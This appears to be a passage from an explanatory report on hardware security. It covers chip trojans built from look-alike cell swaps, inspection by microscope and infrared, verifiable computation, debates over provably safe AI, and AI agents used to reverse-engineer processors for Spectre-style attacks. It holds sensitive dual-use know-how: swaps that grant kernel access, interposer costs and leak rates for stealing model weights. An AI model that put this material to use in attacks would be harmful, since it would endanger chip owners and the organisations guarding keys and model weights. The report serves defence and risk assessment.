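| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | 0.030% | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | 0.001% | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | 0.002% | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | 0.025% | 36 hours |

An engineer could check the 517 false alarms by eye. Dust or debris had caused 161 of them. All three missed changes were replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. Puschner and colleagues thought better images and software might find them.

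Dorschel and colleagues tested this on the same images. They averaged many examples of each cell, then compared the positions of the vias, the small vertical connections that appear as bright dots. Their method found all the replaced cells, including the three missed in 2023. On the 28 nm chip, it reduced false alarms about replaced cells from 343 to 91. On the 65 nm chip, it raised them from 6 to more than 5,000, because the program misidentified bright specks in the images as vias.

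The 2023 team had chosen its changes at random, but an attacker would choose more carefully. Dorschel and colleagues searched each library for cells that look alike but have different functions. They found five pairs with identical via patterns at 28 nm, one each at 40 nm and 90 nm, and a near-identical pair at 65 nm. Most of the look-alikes are opposites, such as a buffer, which passes a signal on unchanged, and an inverter, which flips it. Sharper images of the vias wouldn't distinguish the identical pairs, because their vias are in the same places.

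The team altered layouts of Ibex, an open-source RISC-V core, to show what an attacker could do with such pairs. Two swaps at 28 nm, or three at 65 nm, made the privilege-checking circuit always grant permission, so any program could read the kernel's memory. The swaps needed no new wires or extra space, so filling the layout's empty areas would not have prevented them. The team didn't manufacture the chips. The trojan has no trigger, so simply testing a forbidden operation would expose it. Hiding it from that test would take more swaps.

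As a remedy, Dorschel and colleagues rebuilt the 28 nm design without the nine cell types in the five identical pairs, which increased its area by only 0.013% and its power use by only 0.022%. An attacker can still insert one of the banned cells, but it will no longer look like the cell it replaces. This protects only against swaps of whole cells. Finding altered dopants takes a more sensitive kind of imaging, which is expensive to do over a whole chip.

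Nobody has published a comparable test on the much smaller transistors in current server processors. Cells in the 28 nm library were more alike on average than those in the other three libraries. Dorschel and colleagues expect this trend to continue, but a single 28 nm library is weak evidence for it.

### How many chips to destroy

Suppose 1% of the chips in a large delivery are altered and the laboratory recognises every altered chip it examines. If it destroys 300 chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one is

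1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

At 36 hours of imaging each, 300 chips would occupy one microscope for 450 days. If 1% of chips are altered and the laboratory recognises only 70% of those it images, the chance of finding at least one among the 300 is 1 − 0.993³⁰⁰ ≈ 88%. If the attacker used look-alike cells, the chance could be zero for any number of chips.

A company often needs to examine far fewer than 300 chips. A foundry prints its chips from a shared set of masks, so a change to the masks affects every chip made from them. Examining one chip thoroughly may therefore be enough. To alter only 1% of the chips this way, an attacker would need a second set of masks. Wahby and colleagues estimate that a full set costs several million dollars for the latest generations of chips. Large samples are more useful against someone who mixes in altered or counterfeit chips later, during packaging or delivery.

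Sampling almost never catches an attacker who targets one customer. If one chip in 100,000 is altered, a random sample of 300 includes it with probability 300 ÷ 100,000 = 0.3%. If the attacker swaps the chip after the laboratory takes its sample, the probability is zero. The customer therefore needs a way to inspect the chip they will use.

### Seeing through the back of a chip

Silicon is opaque to visible light but becomes transparent to infrared at wavelengths between about 1,000 and 1,100 nm. Ordinary digital cameras can detect some light in that range with their infrared filter removed. In *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (2023), the hardware designer Andrew "bunnie" Huang used this to photograph chips already soldered to circuit boards. He shone 1,070 nm light through the back of each chip and recorded the reflections from the lowest metal layer. The chip still works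 afterwards, so the owner can inspect it and then use it.

One chip was 3.9 mm wide and spanned 2,330 pixels, so each pixel covered about 1.7 micrometres. The sharpest image reached 1.13 micrometres per pixel, close to the limit for this wavelength. A typical logic gate at 28 nm is only about 0.8 micrometres tall, so the method can't identify single gates. It can show how many memory blocks a chip has and measure their size to within a few rows or columns. The chip's package must leave the back of the silicon exposed, as many phone and processor packages do.

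The two cell swaps in the Ibex core and the single cell that A2 needed would be too small to see in infrared images. Huang proposes combining the images with a self-test built into the chip. The test would mix data from normal operation into a checksum, so that a trojan would need extra memory and gates to fake the right answer. The designer could make the test depend on enough data that any circuit that could fake the answer would be large enough to show up in the images. Huang estimates that a few bits would do at 28 nm, but hasn't built such a chip to test this. Simple logic locking would not be enough, because an attacker who knows the key can get around it with a few gates.

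X-rays from a particle accelerator can show much finer detail without destroying the chip. But the owner has to send the chip to one of the few suitable laboratories and back, which gives couriers and staff a chance to tamper with it.

### Checking the results instead of the chip

Zebra, a system by Wahby and colleagues, checks a chip's results instead of inspecting the chip. A fast chip from an untrusted foundry does a calculation and must prove to a slower, trusted chip that the result is right. The slower chip can come from an old factory that the company controls. Checking a result takes much less work than repeating the calculation.

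The calculation has to consist of layers of additions and multiplications, all modulo a large prime *p*. The check goes like this:

1. The fast chip reports its output. The numbers in each layer of the calculation, including the output, define a polynomial.
2. The trusted chip evaluates the output's polynomial at a random point. If even one reported number is wrong, the result will almost certainly differ from the correct one, because two different polynomials of low degree agree at very few points.
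3. The correct value at that point equals a sum over the gates that produced the output. The two chips go through a series of questions and answers about this sum, which turns the claim about the output into a claim about the layer before it.
4. They repeat this for each layer until they reach the input, which the trusted chip already has and can check directly.

The questions in step 3 are known as the sumcheck protocol. Take *f*(*x*, *y*) = 3*x* + 5*y* + 2*xy* with *p* = 101, and suppose the fast chip claims that the values of *f* add up to 18 when *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1. It sends 8*t* + 5 as the formula for *f*(*t*, 0) + *f*(*t*, 1). The trusted chip checks that the formula's values at 0 and 1, which are 5 and 13, add up to 18. It then picks a random number, say 7, at which the formula gives 61. The fast chip now has to show that *f*(7, 0) and *f*(7, 1) add up to 61, so it sends 19*t*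 + 21 as the formula for *f*(7, *t*). The values at 0 and 1 are 21 and 40, which add up to 61. The trusted chip picks another random number, say 4, gets 97 from the formula, and calculates *f*(7, 4) itself. The result is also 97, so it accepts the claim.

Now suppose the fast chip reports 20. The true formula gives 18, so the chip has to send a false one, such as 8*t* + 6. Two different straight lines meet at no more than one point, so the two formulas give different values at a random number with a probability of at least 100/101. At 7, the false formula gives 62 instead of 61. The chip then has to send another false formula to support 62, and the trusted chip's calculation at the end will almost certainly give a different result from the fast chip's.

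With two variables this saves nothing. With 28, the sum has 2²⁸ terms, or about 268 million, but the exchange takes only 28 rounds.

Zebra uses much larger primes, such as 2⁶¹ − 1. For a calculation with 20 layers of 16,384 gates each, the formula in *Verifiable ASICs* puts the chance of accepting a wrong output at no more than

(14 + 5 × 20 × 14) ÷ 2⁶¹ ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹⁶.

This limit holds no matter how the untrusted foundry altered its chip or how much computing power the chip has, a kind of guarantee that no inspection method gives.

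### What the guarantee costs and leaves out

Zebra's fast chip has to do far more work than the calculation alone requires. This is practical only because newer chips use so much less energy per operation. One multiplication takes 220 nanojoules on the 350 nm technology that Wahby and colleagues chose for the trusted chip, and 0.21 nanojoules on a 45 nm chip, about a thousandth as much.

The fair baseline for Zebra is a trusted 350 nm chip that runs the whole calculation. Zebra was more efficient than this baseline only when the untrusted chip's technology was more than a decade newer and the calculation had tens of thousands of operations. With a 7 nm untrusted chip, it was two to three times as efficient for large number-theoretic transforms, which are used in signal processing and some cryptography, and about twice as efficient for several hundred elliptic-curve operations run together.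 It was still orders of magnitude less efficient than simply trusting the advanced chip. These figures come from simulations and a cost model because the team did not manufacture the chips.

For every check, the trusted chip also needs fresh data that a trusted party has prepared in advance. At 10,000 checks a second and 10,000 bytes per check, that comes to 8.6 terabytes a day, so Wahby and colleagues suggest delivering the data on encrypted hard drives.

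Comparisons, operations on single bits and memory lookups each take many additions and multiplications to express, and ordinary programs use them constantly. Zebra therefore can't run a verified operating system. It suits a fixed numerical task that someone repeats many times. A company with a trusted modern processor would do better to use that processor for the task.

The protocol guarantees only that accepted results are correct. It doesn't keep data secret, because the untrusted chip receives the inputs and could leak them by radio or through its power use. Wahby and colleagues assume the system's builder isolates the chip, perhaps with shielding and a separate power supply. The protocol also doesn't guarantee availability. The chip can stop answering or give wrong answers until the system has to shut down, which could be all an attacker wants from a chip in a missile or a power station.

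A simpler arrangement is to have two foundries make the same design, run both chips and compare their outputs. This works for any program whose outputs can be compared, and costs about twice as much as one chip. It fails if the foundries cooperate or the same attacker has compromised both, and there are few advanced foundries to choose from. It also doesn't protect secrets, because either chip can leak them.

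### What open designs add

OpenTitan is an open-source design for a security chip that checks a computer's software at startup. Google began the project, and lowRISC manages it. The chip uses the Ibex core. Huang's later project, Baochip, is a small RISC-V chip with most of its circuit code published.

Anyone can look for mistakes in an open design or prove theorems about it. Openness also makes inspecting the chip more useful, because inspectors can work out from the source how many memory blocks there should be and how large. Huang notes that inspectors of a closed chip don't know what they are looking at or what to look for.

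But published code doesn't show what the foundry did. A buyer who can't inspect the finished chip has to trust the foundry just as much as with a closed design. The code also isn't enough for a comparison like the one Puschner and colleagues made, which needs the final layout. Foundries usually keep the details of their cell libraries confidential, so even an open project may be unable to publish the whole layout.

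An open design also helps attackers by showing them which register holds the privilege level. A2 and the Ibex trojan both targeted open-source processors. The disadvantage is modest, because foundry staff can work out much of a closed design from its layout, and an open design lets many more people look for its flaws.

### Choosing a method

| Method | Who the company still has to trust | Main cost | Known failure |
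|---|---|---|---|
| Accredited foundry | Everyone with access to the files or masks | Older technology | A dishonest insider |
| Split manufacturing | The second foundry | Moving unfinished chips between factories | Proximity attacks |
| Logic locking | Whoever loads the key | Extra gates and protected memory | Solver attacks |
| Electrical testing | Whoever runs the tests | Low | Small or inactive trojans |
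| Electron microscope | The laboratory | One to two days of imaging per chip, and the chip itself | Look-alike cells, dopants, later swaps |
| Infrared | Nobody else, if the owner does it | A modified camera and an exposed chip | Changes smaller than about a micrometre |
| Verifiable computation | The maker of the slower chip | Far more energy and chip area | Leaks, refusals and most ordinary programs |

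Several of these methods work well together for the small device that holds an organisation's keys. The designer can start from an open, verified core, leave out look-alike cells with almost no drawback, and choose a package with an exposed back. A laboratory can then destructively inspect a few chips from each set of masks, and the owner can check the rest in infrared. An older chip generation is fast enough for signing messages and easier to inspect. Split manufacturing and logic locking are harder to justify, because researchers have repeatedly broken them and they give a buyer nothing to check.

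Someone buying a large server processor can use almost none of this, because the manufacturer keeps the layout secret and the transistors are far smaller than any in the public tests. The buyer has to rely on the manufacturer's own checks, but can ask whether it compares finished chips with the layout, how many it examines, and who holds the files between design and production.

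## Estimating the remaining risk when most software is verified

AI may soon make verified software cheap enough to use almost everywhere. Most of it will run on large processors that their owners can't inspect. The remaining risk then depends on how attackers respond, how quickly owners replace flawed hardware, and whether AI also makes hardware easier to attack.

### Plans to make systems provably safe

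*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes the most ambitious plan. Software would carry a formal proof that it meets its specification, and "provably compliant hardware" would check the proof and run only software whose proof passes. A graphics processor would run only certified AI programs, and a DNA synthesiser would make only permitted sequences. AI would write both the code and the proofs. Nobody would have to trust that AI, because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. The checker for the proof language Metamath, for example, is 300 lines of Python.

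Tegmark and Omohundro argue that only proof can keep out a very capable attacker. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. If a safety property has no proof, some machine that satisfies the axioms violates it, and the attacker may find out how. But a proof doesn't guarantee that a real machine is safe, because the machine may not satisfy the axioms, as Rowhammer showed.

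Tegmark and Omohundro list a rigorous theory of compliant hardware as an open problem, along with proofs that a device detects every physically possible attack. Such a device might sense temperature, pressure, radiation and electric fields, and delete its keys if someone tampers with it. An attacker could trigger the deletion on purpose to disable the device. Tegmark and Omohundro mention Intel's SGX as an existing way to protect secrets. Two years later, the WireTap attack extracted an SGX attestation key.

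Dalrymple and colleagues' *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes a broader family of approaches, each with three parts. A world model predicts the effects of an AI system's actions, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The verifier's guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of harm. The hardware assumption is part of the world model.

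### Does the proof describe this machine?

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs are about symbols rather than the physical world, where the dangers are. Engineers verified software for the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars, but their proofs did not cover the landing itself or a defective transistor in the computer. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk of failure on Mars missions to software. About half of all Mars missions have failed, so perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

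Dickson also asks how a buyer can know that a proof describes the machine in front of them, which may have a manufacturing defect or a backdoor. Dickson concludes that guarantees about physical devices need intensive, continuous inspection, which creates new risks by giving inspectors so much access.

Chip inspection partly answers this, although nobody has published a test of it on chips as advanced as current server processors. A single inspection also can't detect later tampering. Dickson is right that a server in somebody else's building needs continuous inspection.

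*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), by a co-author of the framework, accepts that every guarantee is about a model but denies that the model has to be exact. The model can be designed to overestimate the range of possible outcomes. For example, a prediction that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be correct without giving the exact temperature. The theorem about guard rows in memory works this way, though it still depends on an engineer correctly measuring how far the disturbance reaches.

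*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* also recommends monitoring the system while it runs and switching to a safer mode if it departs from the model. One commenter on the paper called the idea of useful overestimates "risible" and argued that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. The argument about monitoring is weak, because the guarantee depends on assumptions and monitoring can check whether they hold. Error counters and voltage sensors already do this, although they can't detect a probe that reads signals without changing them.

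*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel on a more basic worry, that a safety proof could lose its relevance when physicists next revise their theories. Omohundro, in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, replies that known physics already predicts the result of every experiment at everyday energies. Another commenter points out that engineers rarely calculate from fundamental physics and instead use separate approximations for each kind of device, relying on measurements to connect them.

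The history of hardware attacks supports that commenter's view. Rowhammer, voltage glitches and power leakage all involve the known physics of ordinary electronics, which software models left out.

In that discussion, Omohundro claims less than the title of the 2023 paper, which calls provably safe systems "the only path to controllable AGI" (artificial general intelligence). He accepts that nobody can prevent all physical failures, and wants engineers to limit their probability and the damage they do. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark says AGI without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as it is illegal to sell drugs without them. A bound for a real system would have to include an estimate of the risk from hardware attacks, and there is little data to base that estimate on.

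In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write verified tools but doesn't consider this a substitute for work on AI safety. For securing the world's software, the practical disagreement is about how much the hardware limit matters.

### Three views of the hardware limit

One view is that hardware limits how far verification can reduce risk. Even perfect software leaves the hardware risk *h* unchanged, and no theorem can stop someone from tampering with a physical device. Attackers look for the easiest route, so a determined one will use whatever the proofs don't cover. If a foreign state has decided to steal from an organisation, verified software may change the method without preventing the theft.

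Others reply that the limit matters little because physical attacks don't scale. A criminal can use one software flaw against a million machines overnight, from another country. An attacker using an interposer has to travel to each server, open it and risk arrest. If every attacker had to do that, the world would be much safer than it is now, even if *h* never fell.

On an optimistic view, verified hardware will keep lowering the remaining risk. That risk comes from many separate weaknesses, and designers know remedies for several. Proofs already rule out speculative leaks in some small processors, row counters could stop Rowhammer, and a tree of counters would detect DDRop's dropped writes. If proofs become easier to produce, such protection could reach larger chips one generation at a time.

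All three views are partly right. How much weight each deserves depends on what attackers, owners and AI do next.

### Where attackers go when software flaws are scarce

Suppose 1,000 attackers each have a target, that breaking in through software costs $5,000, and that doing it through hardware costs $50,000. Verification then raises the cost of the software route to $1 million. These figures are invented, but they show how attackers might move:

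| Value of the target | Attackers | Route before | Route after |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 900 | Software | None, since both cost too much |
| $100,000 | 90 | Software | Hardware |
| $10 million | 10 | Software | Hardware |

The number of attacks falls by 90%, from 1,000 to 100. But the total value of the targets falls by only 8%, from $118 million to $109 million, because the attackers who switch to hardware attack the most valuable targets. Verified software would therefore help most people a great deal, but would help the most attractive targets much less.

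Many attackers would probably steal passwords or bribe staff before attacking hardware. There is some evidence that attackers turn to hardware when the software is hard to break and they have the device in hand. In Raspberry Pi's contest to extract a secret from the RP2350, every successful attack disturbed the chip or read its memory physically. The contest invited such attacks, though, so it is weak evidence of how ordinary criminals behave.

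Software flaws are not yet scarce, even in the layers closest to the hardware. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) describes the bug in EDK II, the code behind most server firmware. An attacker who can reach a machine while it boots over a network can crash it without a password. If they also know the firmware version, they can run their own code before the operating system loads. In Google's laboratory, this allowed a machine with Secure Boot on to start an unsigned operating system. A verified kernel would not protect against this attack, because the attacker could load another operating system in its place.

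Intel and AMD disclosed more than 200 vulnerabilities in November 2026, including critical flaws in the software for Intel's TDX and many bugs in AMD's graphics products (Kovacs, 2026, *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday*). As long as firmware and drivers have this many bugs, most attackers have little reason to study circuits. Hardware attacks will probably increase first against the few systems whose firmware is also verified.

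### Which attacks work from a distance

The argument that hardware attacks don't scale is true only of those that require a visit:

| What the attacker needs | Examples | Does verified software help? | Cost of another target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to send requests | Hertzbleed | No | Little money, but a day or more per key |
| A program on the machine | Rowhammer, Spectre | Yes, unless the attacker is allowed to run programs | Low on the same model |
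| Control of the host system | Plundervolt, Mior, Staleus | Against intruders, but not a dishonest operator | Low on the same model |
| Contact with the machine | Interposers, lasers, power probes | No | Another visit |
| Access before delivery | Trojans, implants | No | None if the change is in the chip design; otherwise another interception |

Cloud providers let strangers run programs on their machines, so they can't dismiss Rowhammer and Spectre on the grounds that hardware attacks don't scale.

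For interposers the argument is much stronger. DDRop's parts cost $159 per server, so equipping 100,000 servers would cost

100,000 × $159 = $15.9 million.

A government could easily afford that, but it would also need 100,000 visits. At three minutes each, the time reported for the similar TEE.fail attack, the work inside the servers alone would take 5,000 hours. If the data centre's staff notice one visit in 1,000, the attacker has an even chance of being caught within about 690 visits.

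An attacker with physical access often needs only one server. Every machine that runs a copy of an AI model has to load the same weights, so an attacker who reads one machine's memory may get the whole model. A stolen attestation key can make an unprotected server look genuine to customers anywhere. An assessor estimating the risk from physical attacks should first ask what someone could steal from a single machine, and then how many machines there are.

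Remote leaks are less suited to stealing large files. A model with a trillion weights of one byte each fills a terabyte. At 17,000 bytes a second, the fastest speculative leak described earlier, copying it would take

10¹² ÷ 17,000 ≈ 59 million seconds,

or almost two years. Stealing a key is far quicker, and someone who had already obtained an encrypted copy of the weights would need only the key.

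### How long flawed hardware stays in use

If owners retire 20% of the remaining flawed machines each year, the share still in use after *n* years is 0.8ⁿ:

| Years | Flawed machines still in use |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 5 | 33% |
| 10 | 11% |

Now suppose that a software patch reaches 20% of the unpatched machines each week. About half the machines are still vulnerable after three weeks and a third after five, the same percentages as before but in weeks instead of years.

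How quickly flawed hardware is replaced depends on its owner. A company that replaces each server after five years, and whose servers are evenly spread in age, would have 40% of the flawed ones left after three years and none after five. Owners of industrial equipment may keep it far longer. In the discussion of Dickson's essay, Omohundro predicts that society won't replace its insecure power-grid and train controllers until a major event forces it to.

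Owners also can't start replacing flawed machines until a corrected chip goes on sale. If that takes two years, half the flawed machines will still be in use about five years after someone finds the flaw, and the manufacturer may have sold more of them in the meantime.

Many hardware flaws can be mitigated without replacing the hardware. The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026) describes side-channel flaws in a recent AMD server processor that customers can mitigate by updating the operating system and restarting their virtual machines. Firmware updates take longer. The EDK II fix exists, but manufacturers are releasing it one server model at a time. Owners have to replace the machine only when neither kind of update can help, as with memory encryption that doesn't check whether data is fresh.

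These rates show how quickly verified hardware could lower the limit. Take the 2% hardware risk used as an illustration earlier. Suppose 1.5 points of it come from design flaws that verified processors would remove, and 0.5 points from tampering that they would not. If every replacement machine had a verified processor, the average risk after *n* years would be

0.5% + 1.5% × 0.8ⁿ.

The remaining risk is about 1.3% after three years, 1.0% after five and 0.7% after ten. It never drops below 0.5%, because a proof about the design doesn't stop someone from tampering with the hardware. The decline can't begin yet, because nobody sells a fully verified server processor.

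### AI as attacker and defender

Spectre attacks depend on details that manufacturers don't publish and that differ between processors. Researchers work them out by experiment, which takes a lot of skilled labour. In *ProcReverser*, Lyu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) gave this work to a team of AI agents. One designs an experiment, another reviews it, a third writes the test program, a fourth diagnoses failures and a fifth interprets the measurements.

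The agents have 26 tasks, such as finding how many return addresses a processor can store. On the C910, a commercial RISC-V chip, the researchers could check the answers to 16 tasks against published information. The agents attempted each of these five times. They were right in 65 of the 80 attempts and got 15 of the 16 tasks right at least once. They ran on GLM-5.3-Flash, a general-purpose model that anyone can pay to use.

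During development, the agents sometimes accepted an explanation without running the control experiments needed to rule out others. Lyu and colleagues therefore made them record their predictions in advance and had a program check the predictions against the raw measurements.

ProcReverser finds properties of processors rather than new flaws. Attackers need those properties to adapt a known attack to a new chip, and defenders need them to check whether a defence works on it. By contrast, Lyu and colleagues describe *uGen* (2026) as a system of agents that writes and adapts demonstration attacks on processors. According to the survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026), AI agents also reduce the expertise and cost required for power and emission analysis.

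There seems to be no clear public case from 2026 of AI discovering a new flaw in a commercial chip's circuits. The closest case is the EDK II bug, which is in firmware. Google's AI pipeline found it in May, and Anthropic's model found it independently in September, working from the code alone. If two companies' models can find the same bug within four months, an attacker's model could probably find it too. The Hacker News reports that Anthropic's model also wrote a fix, tests and detection rules. AI therefore helped defenders considerably, and most of the remaining delay is in getting the fix onto servers.

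Defenders have the advantage before a chip is manufactured, because they have the full design and can correct any flaws their AI finds. Once the chip is on sale, attackers can experiment on it as much as they like, and defenders may be unable to fix a flaw even if they find it.

Faster discovery is therefore more dangerous in hardware than in software. If each software flaw stays open for five weeks on average, 52 new flaws a year leave about five open at any time. One unpatchable hardware flaw a year also leaves about five open if machines last five years on average. If AI doubled both rates of discovery, software makers could keep the number at five by halving patch times, but hardware owners would have to replace their machines twice as often. In the near term, AI will probably help hardware attackers more than defenders, unless manufacturers use it heavily on the chips they are designing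 now.

### What cheap proofs can't supply

Dickson and Omohundro disagreed in 2024 about how much AI would help. Dickson expected it to improve theorem proving but saw little evidence that it would help build accurate models of the world. Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026.

That forecast turned out to be cautious. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is in Lean, and the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The labour of writing proofs has become less of an obstacle for software too. Kaashoek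 and Zeldovich verified the xv6 kernel in 102 days, with AI agents writing most of the proofs.

Unlike a theorem in pure mathematics, a theorem about a computer is useful only if a physical machine matches its assumptions, and an engineer still has to test whether it does.

When proofs are easy to produce, mistakes in the processor model do more harm. If developers verify 1,000 programs against the same model, one error in it could undermine all 1,000 guarantees.

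ProcReverser shows that AI can help with the measurements too, so Dickson was probably too pessimistic about models of processors. But a single attempt by the agents was wrong about one time in five, and the agents only measured behaviour that software can observe, so they couldn't detect whether someone had put a board under the memory.

### Who has to plan for a state

Most organisations don't need to defend against every attack in this field. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues (2024), at the research institute RAND, ranked defences by the attacker they should stop. Their report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, is about stolen AI models, but the ranking is useful for other secrets as well. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by a security firm whose chief executive was a co-author, counts 38 distinct ways to attack and five security levels. The last column below is not from RAND. It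 matches each level with the hardware attacks covered earlier:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Hardware attacks to add to the plan |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Published attacks that updates already block |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets | Rowhammer and Spectre on shared machines |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Interposers, and faults or probes on stolen devices |
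| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | Intercepted shipments and implants |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Altered chips and flaws that nobody has published |

Interposers are at SL3 because a technician with a key to the server room can now afford one. Any organisation that worries about dishonest staff should plan for them.

Far fewer organizations have to plan for SL4 and SL5. They include the leading AI developers, armed forces, and companies whose signing keys protect millions of other machines. A hospital or an ordinary business usually gains more from current updates and well-protected passwords than from inspecting its chips. It could still receive altered hardware if someone tampered with every unit of a product, but it can do little about that alone.

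An organisation that would be a state's top-priority target needs far more than verified software. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to protect American AI systems and lists hardware security as the first need. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, including buildings and hardware purchases.

An AI developer that starts today to replace 20% of its remaining old servers each year with better-protected ones will still have about a third of the old ones in five years. It can protect its most valuable models much sooner by moving them to the new servers first and deleting every copy on the old ones.
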